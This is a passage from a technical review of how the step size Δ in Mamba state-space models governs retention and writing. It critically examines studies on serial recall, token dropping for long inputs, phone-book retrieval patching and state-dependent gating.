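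Long-memory channels are concentrated in certain layers of Falcon Mamba, and layer 17 has far more of them than most. Layer 17 also stood out in Yamamoto and colleagues' study, but in a 24-layer model, where it is about 70% of the way up. In Falcon Mamba, it is about a quarter of the way up, so the shared number is probably a coincidence.

### What the product leaves out

The product measures retention, one of the three factors in a token's weight. It doesn't show whether the layer wrote anything worth keeping. A channel with tiny step sizes at every token can score close to 1 while its state stays near zero.

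The first token is a partial exception, because its own step size isn't in the product. If Δ is 0.5 at the first token and tiny afterwards, the layer writes that token strongly and keeps it. If Δ is tiny from the start, the score is the same but the layer hardly writes the token. However, the answer to the query is the object, which is the third token of its triple. In a channel with the initial rates, the limit of 0.03 on the accumulated step size also caps the gain with which the layer can write the first object. The write can still be substantial if B and x are large. Falcon Mamba constrains B more than the original design does, because Zuo and colleagues normalize B, C and Δ to make training more stable.

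A channel can also score high without a low Δ. Over 31 steps, a mode with A = −1 and Δ = 0.0005 keeps 98.5% of a write, and so does a mode with A = −0.001 and Δ = 0.5. The write gain is a thousand times larger in the second case. Airlangga and colleagues associate long memory with small Δ, but this holds only when A is fixed. They would have to report A and Δ separately in their test to show which gives these channels their long memory.

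Finally, what a channel retains may never reach the output, because the read projection or the output gate can suppress it at the query.

### Wiping the channels at the first triple

Airlangga and colleagues tested the channels by setting their decay factors to 0 at the first triple, in the three layers with the most long-memory channels. Recall of the first triple dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels barely changed recall.

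This intervention is more specific than raising Δ, because it erases the old state without strengthening the new write. Lakretz and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the LSTM number units, whose forget gates they observed but did not set.

Under the update equation, a decay factor of 0 makes the new state Δ_t B_t x_t, so the current token still enters and everything before it is erased. Airlangga and colleagues instead describe the effect as blocking early information from entering the long-memory channels. At the first token, the intervention does nothing because the state is empty. At the relation, it removes the subject's write, and at the object, it removes the relation's. The object's own write survives unless the intervention also covers a later token, and because of the convolution, this write can contain traces of the subject and relation. Airlangga and colleagues place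 the intervention at "the timestep of the first triplet", but a triple has three tokens, so it is unclear what was lost.

The random control shows that the damage doesn't come merely from disturbing that many channels, but it is a fairly weak control. Most channels forget the first triple before the query anyway, so wiping them early removes little that would have lasted. A stricter control would wipe channels that retain equally well but receive weak writes. This would show whether the retention score identifies channels that matter or only excludes those that can't matter. Wiping the selected channels after a middle triple would also test whether they hold the whole list. If they do, recall should get worse for every triple up to that point.

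When the two cutoffs were varied between 0.5 and 0.9, the largest drop in Falcon Mamba came from requiring 90% of the modes to keep at least 0.5. This is odd because, in any given layer, that condition wipes only some of the channels that would be wiped if just 50% of the modes had to keep that much. This may be because the cutoffs also change which layers have the most qualifying channels, or it may be noise from the small number of sequences.

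In Mamba 1.4B, the effect is weaker. Wiping the channels of a single layer hardly changed recall of the first triple in longer lists. The plotted accuracies range from about 0.46 to 0.48 for 16 triples and from about 0.12 to 0.14 for 32, a difference of about one answer in 50 sequences. Wiping three layers clearly lowered recall on lists of eight and 16, most of all with both cutoffs at 0.5, but lowered it less on lists of 32. Airlangga and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the largest drop, so the effect would probably be somewhat smaller on new sequences. They suggest that a smaller model spreads its long memory over more layers. They also note that at 32 triples the model already recalls so little of the first one that wiping can't lower recall much further.

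Bajaj and colleagues also found that a small share of channels matters for recall, but they selected channels by a gradient score instead of by decay. In Falcon3-Mamba, removing the contributions of the top 5% cut the recall signal by 92.6%, against 11.0% for random channels. At 1%, removing random channels cut the signal more than removing the selected ones (35.7% against 11.2%). The 5% result supports a sparse set of important channels, but they did not compute the channels' retention, so it is unknown whether these are the slow-decaying ones.

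### Why retention alone can't explain the U

The intervention supports the claim that the first triple depends on long-memory channels, but it doesn't explain why the model recalls that triple better than the middle ones. A later token passes through fewer decay factors, none of them above 1, so every mode keeps a middle triple at least as well as the first. If recall depended only on retention, accuracy would rise steadily from the start of the list to the end.

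The first triple's advantage must therefore come from how the model writes it, how the model reads it or how other triples interfere with it. In a separate experiment, Airlangga and colleagues started the state at random values between 0 and 1 instead of at zero, one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 31 improved recall from the middle and flattened the U. They suggest that the usual empty state favors early items. But within the layer, the starting state only adds its own fading term to every output and leaves the triples' contributions unchanged. It must help the middle by changing what later layers do with layer 31's output, which they did not trace. They show this result for only one of 64 layers, so it would also need repeating on new sequences.

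A token-dependent Δ isn't necessary for a primacy effect. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained single-layer S4 models, whose step sizes do not depend on the token. The models memorized 64 to 256 random integers, then judged whether each of a series of integers had been among them. They were most accurate on the integers presented first, while an LSTM trained the same way was about equally accurate at all positions. Morita notes that a small step size gives distant inputs relatively large weights but makes neighboring inputs harder to tell apart. S4's modes are complex-valued and can oscillate as they decay, so its mechanism may not carry over to Mamba. Still, a primacy effect in Mamba does not by itself show that the model adjusts Δ to protect early tokens.

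The equations explain recency better, because the last triples have passed through the fewest decay factors. Airlangga and colleagues inserted 192 or 384 random tokens between the list and the query. Accuracy fell at all positions, and most at the recent ones. In any single mode, the extra tokens shrink all triples by the same factor, so this pattern requires modes that decay at different rates. Fast modes hold only the end of the list and lose it over the random tokens, while slow modes keep much of the whole list. This explanation fits the result well, but the random tokens also write to the state and could interfere with the triples in other ways.

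### Repeated tokens and the size of the step

To test how Δ responds to repetition, Airlangga and colleagues made sequences of 64 tokens in which one token repeats with a period of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 positions. With a period of 64, the token never recurs and the sequence is effectively random. They recorded Δ in every layer and averaged it over channels. For an overall figure, they also averaged over layers. The plotted averages range from roughly 0.05 to 0.25.

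Their statements about the outcome do not all agree:

| Result or statement | What goes with frequent repetition |
|---|---|
| Δ averaged over layers and channels | smaller Δ, so slower forgetting |
| Δ by layer, in the main text | little difference in the size of Δ in early layers, smaller Δ in deeper ones |
| Δ by layer, in a figure caption | larger Δ in early layers, so faster forgetting |
| Weight of early tokens in the last state | weaker contributions |
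| Abstract, on repeated relations | a greater tendency to forget intermediate items |

The overall average of Δ is lower when a token recurs often, and this first result still holds as an observation. The caption contradicts the main text about early layers, so the direction of the effect there is unclear. The abstract's statement doesn't follow from the measured Δ either, because a smaller Δ at a given A means more of the old state remains.

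The small steps and weak early contributions in the fourth row can occur together if slow modes supply most of what remains of the early tokens. A smaller Δ slows forgetting but also lowers the write gain, and in slow modes the lower gain can outweigh the slower decay. If Δ is constant and the B and C entries are 1, a token 60 steps back has a weight of Δ exp(60ΔA). At A = −0.05, this is 0.043 for Δ = 0.05 and 0.118 for Δ = 0.25, so the larger step size gives the old token more weight. At A = −1, the order reverses, with 0.0025 for the smaller step size and almost nothing for the larger.

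This also suggests how to repair the abstract's claim. A model may recall intermediate items poorly because it wrote them weakly, even though it forgets slowly. Airlangga and colleagues say something close to this in their discussion. With small step sizes, they say, the model relies more on its history than on new input, which could explain the deeper dip for repeated relations. To support this explanation, they would need to measure Δ on the recall lists, then raise Δ at the middle triples and see whether recall improves. So far, the link between the periodic sequences and the recall task is a conjecture, and the missing second cue explains the deeper dip at least as well.

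The two versions of the recall task also differ less in repetition than their labels suggest. Both have a full stop every four tokens, and the version that repeats the relation adds a second recurring token.

Δ also may not respond to repetition at all. In Falcon Mamba's first layer, the convolution covers four tokens, so Δ can reflect two copies of a token only if they are at most three positions apart. For the longer periods, a difference in that layer can come only from how often particular tokens occur. With a period of 2, half of the sequence is the same token, and if that token has a low Δ, the average falls. Deeper layers, however, can receive information about earlier copies. Comparing Δ at the other positions, or at the first and later copies of the same token, would separate a response to repetition from the effect of the tokens themselves.

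### Separate controls for writing and forgetting

Airlangga and colleagues see the double role of Δ as a likely limitation of Mamba. They propose either removing Δ from the write term, since B already depends on the token, or adding another gate, so that a layer could store a new item at full strength without erasing older ones. They did not train a model with either change. LSTMs have separate gates for writing and forgetting, and Gated DeltaNet partly separates the two.

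The separation could help substantially if the long-memory channels have ordinary rates and keep early tokens through a tiny Δ, because they can then write later items only weakly unless B and x make up for it. It would help less if their rates are close to 0, because they can already write with a large Δ and lose almost nothing.

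## Long inputs: the step size as a score of token importance

If a small Δ means that a layer ignores a token, removing the token from that layer should change little. Two methods for running Mamba on long inputs rely on this when they use Δ to choose which tokens to drop. They therefore test this reading of Δ by intervention, but the test is imperfect because dropping a token removes both its write to the state and the decay it causes. Even if the decay is small at each token, it adds up over thousands of tokens.

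### How influence fades with distance

If Δ averages 0.01 and A = −1, the accumulated step size S reaches 1 after 100 tokens, and a mode keeps exp(−1), or 37%, of an earlier write. After 1,000 tokens, S is 10 and the mode keeps 0.005%.

Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, which compares Mamba with a new design that puts attention inside a recurrent loop, gives the general condition for influence to decay exponentially. If S is always at least c times the distance between the two tokens, for some positive c, and the slowest mode has rate −λ, then no mode keeps more than e^(−λcd) of a write over d tokens. Horbatko proves a similar bound for the derivative of the layer's output with respect to the earlier token, which includes that token's effect on Δ, B and C. The proof assumes the zero-order hold and leaves out the convolution.

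Long retention therefore needs a long stretch of tokens at which Δ is almost 0, unless the mode's own rate is close to 0. In practice, retention depends on how small c can get. With λ = 1 and c = 0.00001, 90% of a write remains after 10,000 tokens.

With A = −1, the state keeps at least half of what a token wrote to it only if Δ averages at most 0.00035 over the next 2,000 tokens, or 0.00004 over the next 16,000. Most of the models in this section were trained only on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so their training did not require the smaller value.

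### Step sizes beyond the training length

*DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) measures how far back in the input Mamba layers draw information. It averages the distance from the last token to all earlier tokens, weighting each by the absolute value of its unrolled weight in the last token's output. In models with 80 million parameters, this average distance grew with input length, but as a share of that length it fell rapidly once the input was longer than the training sequences.

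They then added up Δ from the second token to the last in each layer of the 130-million-parameter Mamba, averaging over channels. In most layers, the sum is already large on short inputs and grows linearly. These layers rely on nearby tokens, so fast decay does no harm. In layers 16 and 17, which draw on the most distant tokens, the sum starts small and, according to Ben-Kish and colleagues, grows exponentially with length. Both layers were also among those the model needed in Yamamoto and colleagues' passkey test.

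If the average Δ stayed the same on long inputs, its sum would grow linearly with input length. Faster growth means that the average step size rises, which is a problem for any method that uses Δ to score token importance. In layer 16, plots of Δ clearly mark the position of a hidden passkey, but the values become noisy beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Dropping tokens from a whole layer

DeciMamba scores each token by its Δ, averaged over all channels of a layer. The layer keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens, runs the recurrence on only those, and passes the shortened sequence to later layers. In the passkey experiment, the first layer that drops tokens keeps 2,000, and each later one keeps half as many as the one before, down to a minimum of 20. The model drops tokens only while reading the prompt, not while generating an answer.

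Because the score is an average, a token can be important to a few channels and still be dropped from all of them. The results also depend on the layer where dropping begins. Ben-Kish and colleagues select layers that look far back, and their 130-million-parameter model got its best passkey results when they started dropping tokens at layer 12. It failed completely when they started at layer 8. They suggest that the early layers have not yet formed a useful representation of each token. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, find a related limit in Mamba-2, where Δ in the layers that matter for retrieval often does not yet reflect which tokens are relevant.

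For passkey retrieval, Ben-Kish and colleagues fine-tuned the 130-million-parameter model on 2,000-token inputs, with and without token dropping. Without dropping, the model found every passkey up to 8,000 tokens, 80% at 16,000 and none at 32,000. With dropping, it found every passkey up to 128,000 tokens. They tested only five passkey positions at each length.

In a second task, the model had to pick out the document that answers a question. After training on inputs of 11 documents, the two versions were about equally accurate with 10 documents (68.3% without dropping tokens and 67.7% with it). With 100 documents, accuracy was 5.7% without dropping and 37.0% with it. With 160, both versions failed almost every time, with accuracies of 0.3% and 5.3%.

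Dropping also helps without any fine-tuning. On books, it lowers the 1.4-billion-parameter model's perplexity at 20,000 tokens from over 100 to 18.3, and the perplexity with dropping is still 29.3 at 80,000 tokens. On the 16 tasks of LongBench, a benchmark of long documents and code, an instruction-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model improved on 13 with dropping and got worse on two. Many scores stayed low. On TriviaQA questions, which saw one of the larger gains, the score rose from 3.9 to 12.6.

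### Filtering tokens in selected channels

*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) keeps every token in the sequence and changes only how some channels respond. It distinguishes local channels, which cover a short span of recent tokens, from global channels, which cover the whole training length. It classifies each channel by the same product of decay factors as the serial-recall study, but takes the product over a sequence of training length, averages it over the modes and compares it with a much lower threshold θ.

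For a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, θ is 0.05. A head that passes keeps at least 5% of a write over 2,000 tokens, so if the decay is steady, it takes at least 460 tokens to lose half. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba-1, θ is 10^(−30). A channel whose slowest mode has A = −1 and whose Δ averages 0.03 passes that test, although this mode loses half of a write in 23 tokens. The label "global" is therefore misleading for the Mamba-1 model, where the filter also selects channels with quite short memories.

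In a global channel, the filter compares each token's Δ with a cutoff g. If Δ is below g, the filter sets the decay factor to 1 and the write to 0, so the state does not change. Otherwise, the state updates as usual. Ye and colleagues choose g separately for each channel and input length, using the distribution of Δ in five sample texts, so that the total decay over the long input matches the total over a training sequence.

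This rule removes far more than the tokens with Δ near 0. On an input of 16,000 tokens, eight times the training length, it has to cut the accumulated step size to about an eighth. The tokens it keeps have the largest step sizes, so there must be fewer than 2,000 of them, an eighth of the total. The channel skips the rest, including many whose Δ may be ordinary for that channel.

The results are still good. The table gives average scores on LongBench-E, a 13-task version of LongBench. Zamba2 combines Mamba layers with attention.

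| Model | Unmodified | DeciMamba | LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 8.4 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 8.2 | not tested | 17.3 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 11.4 | not tested | 17.8 |

Ye and colleagues chose θ by its average score on this same benchmark, which favors their method somewhat. But Mamba-2's average stayed between 14.9 and 17.3 as θ varied from 0.075 down to 0.00001, so the gain does not depend on one particular value. On RULER, a set of artificial long-input tasks, the filter raised Zamba2's average from 7.0% to 31.6% at 16,000 tokens and from 2.7% to 13.8% at 32,000. The filter did worst on finding the most frequent words in a text, where accuracy at 16,000 tokens fell from 13.7% to 0.7%. That task depends on many occurrences of a word, none of which is important alone, although a similar task improved slightly, from 0.1% to 2.3%.

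### Better ranking or slower forgetting

Suppose that 10,000 tokens each have Δ = 0.0005. At A = −1, each token removes only 0.05% of the state, but together they have an accumulated step size of 5 and leave 0.7% of anything written before them. Dropping them would restore the older memory almost completely, even if they were chosen without regard to their importance.

Ben-Kish and colleagues also tried keeping the top half of the tokens in each of nine layers, rather than a fixed number. Keeping half worked only up to 32,000 tokens, against 128,000 for the fixed number. In training, layer 17 had received 65 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens it received about 1,000 and again lost the beginning of the input. Both versions ranked tokens by the same score, so the difference came from how many they kept.

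Slowing the decay helps even without favoring important tokens. In *MambaExtend*, Azizi, Kundu and colleagues (2025) multiplied Δ by one constant at every token and in every layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, which shrinks all writes equally. At 32,000 tokens, the best constant reduced perplexity from about 268 to 23.5, compared with 3.7 at 2,000 tokens. Since perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, this removes a little over half of the extra loss at the longer length.

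Azizi and colleagues then fitted a separate factor for each layer on a few sample texts. *Mamba Modulation* applies the same procedure to A and compares the methods by their perplexity on books:

| Model and method | Ranks tokens by Δ | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B, unmodified | no | 9.7 | 17.5 | 59.8 | 444.1 |
| DeciMamba | yes | 11.5 | 19.8 | 24.9 | 28.5 |
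| Δ scaled by layer | no | 4.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 1,648.0 |
| A scaled by layer | no | 5.3 | 6.9 | 14.9 | 19.1 |
| A scaled by one constant | no | 44.7 | 63.5 | 75.9 | 114.4 |
| Mamba2-1.3B, unmodified | no | 9.5 | 115.7 | 634.3 | 1,479.5 |
| LongMamba | yes | 10.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Δ scaled by layer | no | 4.3 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 27.5 |
| A scaled by layer | no | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| A scaled by one constant | no | 11.1 | 12.7 | 12.9 | 13.2 |

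In Mamba-2, a single constant for A does about as well as LongMamba at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, so a method can reach that perplexity without ranking tokens. A single constant fails in Mamba-1. The layer-by-layer factors do best in most columns, but they halve perplexity even at 2,000 tokens, where length isn't a problem. Part of their advantage must therefore come from something other than handling long inputs, perhaps from the fitting to sample texts.

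*Mamba Modulation* also disputes that accumulated decay is the root of the failure. Some of the fitted factors for Δ are above 1, so faster forgetting helped in those layers. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the largest state norm in any layer stays near 160 on books of up to 4,000 tokens, then rises to 876 at 8,000 and about 1,240 at 16,000. The unmodified model's perplexity begins to climb over the same range. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some states fail because they accumulate too much. Dropping tokens would help in that case too, because it removes writes. A gain from dropping tokens could therefore come from less decay, fewer writes or a good choice of tokens.

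In the most informative control, Ben-Kish and colleagues kept 8,000 tokens at layer 12 of the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, choosing them by Δ, by the size of the token's vector, or at random. Dropping tokens at random distorted the text badly but still gave better perplexity on the longer inputs than processing every token, so shortening alone accounts for part of the gain. Choosing by Δ worked best, and choosing by vector size came fairly close.

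The advantage over random dropping is stronger evidence for Δ than it may seem, because slower forgetting in the layer where tokens are dropped can't explain it. For example, if eight tokens have Δ = 0.01 and two have Δ = 0.2, the total is 0.48, and at A = −1, 62% of an earlier write survives all ten. Dropping the eight tokens with small Δ reduces the total to 0.40, and 67% survives. Dropping eight at random reduces it to about 0.10 on average, and roughly 91% survives, so random dropping slows forgetting more in that layer. Later layers compute new step sizes for the tokens they receive, and nobody has compared the totals in those layers.

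The random control has a weakness too. Ben-Kish and colleagues measured perplexity on the last 100 tokens, and predicting a word depends heavily on the words just before it. At 40,000 tokens, random dropping removes four fifths of those words. If selecting by Δ keeps more of them, it could give lower perplexity for that reason alone. A fairer control would keep the recent text and drop older tokens at random. The comparison also covers only perplexity, so it doesn't show whether Δ identifies the right tokens in retrieval.

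LongMamba has no such control. Ye and colleagues varied θ and the sample texts, but did not skip random tokens until the total decay reached the same target. Their filter also allows a more direct test, because it sets the write to 0 and the decay factor to 1 at each skipped token, and these changes can be made separately. Changing only the write would show whether the channel depends on what is written at these tokens, and changing only the decay factor would show how much of the gain comes from slower forgetting.

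## Phone-book retrieval: changing the step size of ten tokens

Dropping tokens changes how a layer treats thousands of tokens at once, so it is hard to tell what the step size does at any one token. Yarden and colleagues changed the step sizes of only ten tokens, the digits of a phone number that the model had to repeat later. They used two Mamba-2 language models: an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia with 56 layers, and Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model with 64 layers that Mistral AI tuned to write code on instruction.

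### Asking the question first

In the usual phone-book test, the prompt lists names and numbers before specifying whose number the model must give. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, ran this test on 8-billion-parameter models, including an earlier training run of Nvidia's Mamba-2. A Transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began making mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers tended to have several correct digits in the right places.

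The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* gives the common explanation, which is that the fixed-size state is too small. In Nvidia's model the write projection has 128 entries, so a single head can keep at most 128 writes completely separate. A book of 150 phone numbers has 1,500 digits. The model can spread them over many heads and layers, but we should still expect some interference.

If the prompt names the person before the list, the model needs to keep only ten of those digits. When Waleffe and colleagues also tried this order, accuracy was higher, but it still fell as the book grew, at lengths well below 4,096 tokens. Inputs longer than the training sequences therefore can't explain this failure, although they could explain the failures in the experiments on long inputs.

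Yarden and colleagues used this query-first version. The prompt gives the target's name twice, asks the model to memorize the number, lists the entries, and then asks for the number again. Names are realistic, and each number has ten random digits. An answer counted as correct only if all ten digits matched. They tested 500 prompts at each length, compared with 20 in Waleffe and colleagues' study. Even in this version, Mamba performed far worse than Transformers.

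Putting the query first reduces what the state has to hold only if the model filters out the other entries. If it writes every entry with equal strength, its state fills with distractors, just as it would if the query came last, and a larger state might help. So failure on this task doesn't prove that capacity is irrelevant. A second version of the prompt, with the word "target" directly before the right entry, gives better evidence.

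### What the flag changes

The flag adds at most two tokens to the prompt and doesn't change the names, the numbers or the size of the state. It substantially improves the accuracy of both models, so the state can carry the number to the end of the book in many cases where the model fails without the flag. For most of their experiments, Yarden and colleagues used 150 entries with Nvidia's model and 400 with Codestral, which is more accurate, presumably because of its instruction tuning.

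To test whether the state holds more of the target's information when the flag is present, they replaced the phone numbers with professions drawn from a set of 20, each a single token. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the target's profession from the layer's whole state of 1,048,576 numbers. They read the state after the target's entry and again after later entries. In a book of 150 entries, each profession occurs seven or eight times on average, so the probe has to identify which profession belongs to the target, not just detect which professions are in the book.

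The probes recovered the profession better with the flag than without it. Each probe has almost 21 million weights and could easily overfit, but Yarden and colleagues scored the probes on prompts not used for training, under the same conditions for both versions of the prompt. This evidence is only correlational, like that from the diagnostic classifiers for the GRU, and Yarden and colleagues treat it that way.

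With the flag, the step sizes also distinguish the target's digits more clearly from those of other entries. For this comparison, Yarden and colleagues averaged the output of the linear projection over the heads of each layer, before the bias and softplus that turn it into Δ, because averages of Δ itself had produced artifacts. Suppose that one head's value before the softplus rises from −6 to −5 and another's from 3 to 4. The first head's Δ goes from 0.0025 to 0.0067, nearly three times as much, while the second's goes from 3.05 to 4.02. In an average of Δ, the second head's change would far outweigh the first's. In an average of the projections, both count as a rise of 1. Leaving out the bias doesn't affect the comparison, because each head's bias is the same at every token and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

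So far, the flag coincides with higher accuracy, a better record in the state and a clearer difference in Δ. But "target" could also help independently of the step size, for instance by changing B or the written content so that the model can retrieve the number more easily when it reaches the final question.

### Copying and scaling the step sizes

Yarden and colleagues tested this by patching. They ran each prompt with and without the flag, recorded Δ at the target's ten digits, and copied the values from one run into the other. Patching all layers of Nvidia's model replaces 71,680 numbers (10 tokens × 56 layers × 128 heads), but it patches no other tokens and doesn't change how the model computes B, C and the output gate.

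With the step sizes copied from the flagged run, the model without the flag did nearly as well as if it had seen the flag, so these step sizes are enough to produce most of the improvement. Copying the step sizes from the unflagged run into the flagged run removed the flag's benefit, even though the word "target" was still in the prompt. The flag therefore can't produce the improvement without changing these step sizes.

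They also multiplied the ten tokens' step sizes by a factor, without copying anything. Increasing the step sizes raised accuracy to nearly perfect, and decreasing them lowered it to nearly zero.

The swing in accuracy may exaggerate the change in memory, because an answer counts as correct only if all ten digits are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it gets all ten right 0.6% of the time. This rises to 48% at a per-digit probability of 0.93 and 90% at 0.99. Since Waleffe and colleagues found that wrong answers share digits with the right one, a moderate improvement in per-digit accuracy could turn many wrong answers into correct ones.

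### Writing more or erasing more

Scaling Δ changes both how quickly the state decays and how strongly each token is written to it. In this example, a head has A = −1, Δ is 0.05 at each of the ten digits, and the products of B and x are all 1. The table shows how strongly the first and last digits are represented in the state right after the number, and what share of the content from before the number remains.

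| Factor applied to Δ | First digit | Tenth digit | Share of earlier state left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.200 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.007 |

At a factor of 4, the tenth digit enters four times as strongly as before, but the first digit gains almost nothing because the nine digits after it now erase more. The earlier state changes most, with 14% of it left instead of 61%. That state contains the distractors listed before the target, so weakening it may make the number easier to retrieve. It also contains the target's name from the start of the prompt, but the final question repeats the name. At a factor of 10, this head would lose most of the first digit. Heads with slower decay could retain the first digit at much larger factors, and the good results suggest that the models have enough of these heads.

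If scaling the step size helped mainly by erasing earlier entries, it would help most when the target is near the end of the book, with many distractors before it and few after. Measuring accuracy by position would test this. A more direct test would separate erasure from writing at the ten digits by multiplying either B, which changes only the write, or A, which changes only the decay. *Mamba Modulation* has shown that scaling A is practical, although it does so for whole texts.

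The scaling experiment shows that the rest of the book doesn't necessarily erase the number. Horbatko uses the term "failed freeze time" for cases where Mamba can't keep Δ near 0 long enough to preserve an earlier write. Each entry takes at least 14 tokens, so a target in the middle of a 150-entry book has to survive more than 1,000 tokens before the question. Yarden and colleagues did not change the step size at any of those tokens, and accuracy still came close to perfect. A suitable write at the target can therefore overcome whatever decay those tokens cause at these lengths.

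### Relevance arrives late

The right step sizes would solve the task, but the model doesn't compute them because it would first have to identify the relevant tokens. In Mamba-2, the first layer computes Δ from the token alone, so a 7 in the target's number gets the same step size there as a 7 in any other number, with or without the flag. A higher layer can treat them differently only if the layers below have already marked the token as relevant. With the flag, those layers only have to carry the word "target" forward over a name and a colon. Without it, they have to carry the entry's name forward to the digit, retrieve the requested name from hundreds or thousands of tokens earlier, and compare the two.

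To time this process, Yarden and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict, from the representation of a number's last digit, whether the number was the target's. They trained a second set of probes on each layer's step sizes at the same token. They scored both sets by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target receives a higher score than a randomly chosen distractor.

The probes could decode relevance from the representation within one or two layers with the flag, but only after nearly ten layers without it. The step sizes then came to reflect relevance gradually, over roughly ten more layers.

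With 149 distractors for each target, even an AUC of 0.99 means that one or two distractors score higher than the target on average. The delay might also come partly from the probes. A layer has 128 step sizes per token but 4,096 numbers in the representation, so relevance could be harder to extract from the step sizes. However, the step sizes line up with relevance in far fewer layers when the flag is present, even though those probes are the same size.

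The delay matters only if it occurs in layers that matter for retrieval. To find those layers, Yarden and colleagues repeated the patching, starting with layer 1 and adding one layer at a time up to the top, and looked for the range in which accuracy rose. In the earlier part of this range, the relevant entry is already clear from the representation, but the step sizes do not yet reflect this adequately. Those layers therefore write the target's digits much as they write any others. Recognizing the entry in a higher layer cannot help them, because information moves only upward through the layers while a token is being processed.

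They then patched each layer's whole input, rather than just Δ, at the ten digits. This also changes the written content, the output gate, and B, which sets the modes a token goes into. Accuracy rose in much the same pattern as before, so within this range the other signals seem to add little once Δ is right.

The staged patching has two weaknesses as a way to locate the range. Correcting a write in a low layer changes the input to every layer above, so the higher layers may receive information about which entry is relevant and may then set their own step sizes better. The method also measures only what each layer adds to the layers below it. Starting from the top, or patching a few layers at a time, would show whether the same range stands out.

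### A limit of the design or of training

Yarden and colleagues give two possible reasons for the delay. Training may reward using nearby text more than using a distant instruction. Or the delay may come from the design, because each layer computes Δ from the token's representation alone and the model needs many layers to encode the context in it.

The design can explain the lack of a step-size response to relevance in the first ten layers better than in the next ten. Until the comparison of names is complete, Δ cannot depend on its result, whatever the weights. But the probes and the projection that computes Δ before the softplus are both linear, so once a probe can read relevance from a layer's input, a head in that layer could use nearly the same weights to raise its step size at relevant tokens. The released models don't do this for about another ten layers, which suggests that the delay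 comes from what they learned rather than from a limit on what they can express. Fine-tuning could test this. Waleffe and colleagues expected it to improve phone-book accuracy, and measuring Δ before and after would show whether it shortens the delay.

The interventions can't serve as a remedy because the experimenter has to know where the answer is to scale the right ten tokens, and finding it is most of the model's task. They also don't show how the model selects its answer, since Yarden and colleagues changed Δ only at the target's digits. Scaling up a distractor's digits would help test this. If the model then answered with the distractor's number, it would be repeating whichever number it wrote most strongly, largely regardless of the name in the question. If it still gave the target's number, or failed without giving the distractor's, the stronger write would be helping the model find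 the number by name.

Phone books are also far more regular than ordinary text. Every number has the same length and layout, and exactly one entry matters. Yarden and colleagues reply that a long memory should at least be able to look up a value by its key, so a failure here should count against the architecture. That is reasonable for the failure, but it's less clear that the timing carries over to prose, where relevance is a matter of degree and nearby words often signal it, as the flag does. Both models are also Mamba-2. Yarden and colleagues had no large Mamba-3 models available, so they only conjecture that Mamba-3 behaves similarly.

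Each patch covered all the heads of a layer, so it is also unknown how many heads the effect needs. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* finds that retrieval in both Transformers and state-space models depends on a few heads, some of which gather information from the context while others integrate it into the representation. This is compatible with the patching result, because late step sizes might harm retrieval mainly through a few such heads. Patching one head at a time would test this.

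### Computing the step size from the state

If the design is part of the problem, one remedy is to let Δ depend on the state, much as LSTM gates depend on the previous output. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, propose a layer of this kind, which Yarden and colleagues mention as a direction for future work. For each mode it computes

Δ_t = sigmoid(w h_(t-1))

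h_t = (1 + Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t x_t

where w is a learned constant. The factor 1 + ΔA approximates exp(ΔA) for small steps, and the sigmoid keeps Δ below 1. B and C no longer depend on the token, so all selection goes through Δ. The same token can now get a different step size depending on what came before it.

Single layers were tested on the induction task, using sequences of 16 tokens from a vocabulary of seven. The last token is the trigger, which has appeared once before. The table shows what each change to Mamba's layer contributed.

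| Layer | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba's layer | 784 | 0.69 |
| Simplified decay, constant B and C | 784 | 0.68 |
| Also without redundant parameters | 512 | 0.74 |
| Also with Δ computed from the state | 512 | above 0.99 |
| As above, but without the sigmoid | 512 | 0.16 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the feedback, and it requires the sigmoid. The layer with feedback also needed about 5 million training sequences, compared with 512 million for Mamba's layer, and it still scored above 0.99 when trained on sequences of 256 tokens. Its accuracy was lower, at 0.78, when the trigger was two tokens long. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, it reached 96.6%, while Mamba's layer reached at most 28.6%.

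Mamba's layer scored this low because it was tested in isolation. With two layers and the short convolution, Gu and Dao's Mamba solved the induction task without errors on far longer sequences. The single-layer comparison shows what feedback adds to a bare recurrence, but a deep model may get the same benefit from its other parts. Zattra and colleagues call their layer a proof of principle.

A follow-up paper, *Where Should a Gate Look?* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2026), proves that the difference is fundamental for a single mode. With A = −1 and w = 1, the layer with feedback can solve the induction task for any vocabulary and any length. The update then reduces to the weighted average of the one-mode case, with a gate Δ_t that depends on the old state instead of the token. As an example of how this can work, suppose the trigger is represented by 1,000,000, two other tokens, a and b,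 are represented by −30 and −31, and the state starts at −10.

| Token | Δ | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.000045 | −10.001 |
| trigger | 0.000045 | 35.4 |
| a | almost 1 | −30 |
| b | almost 0 | −30 |
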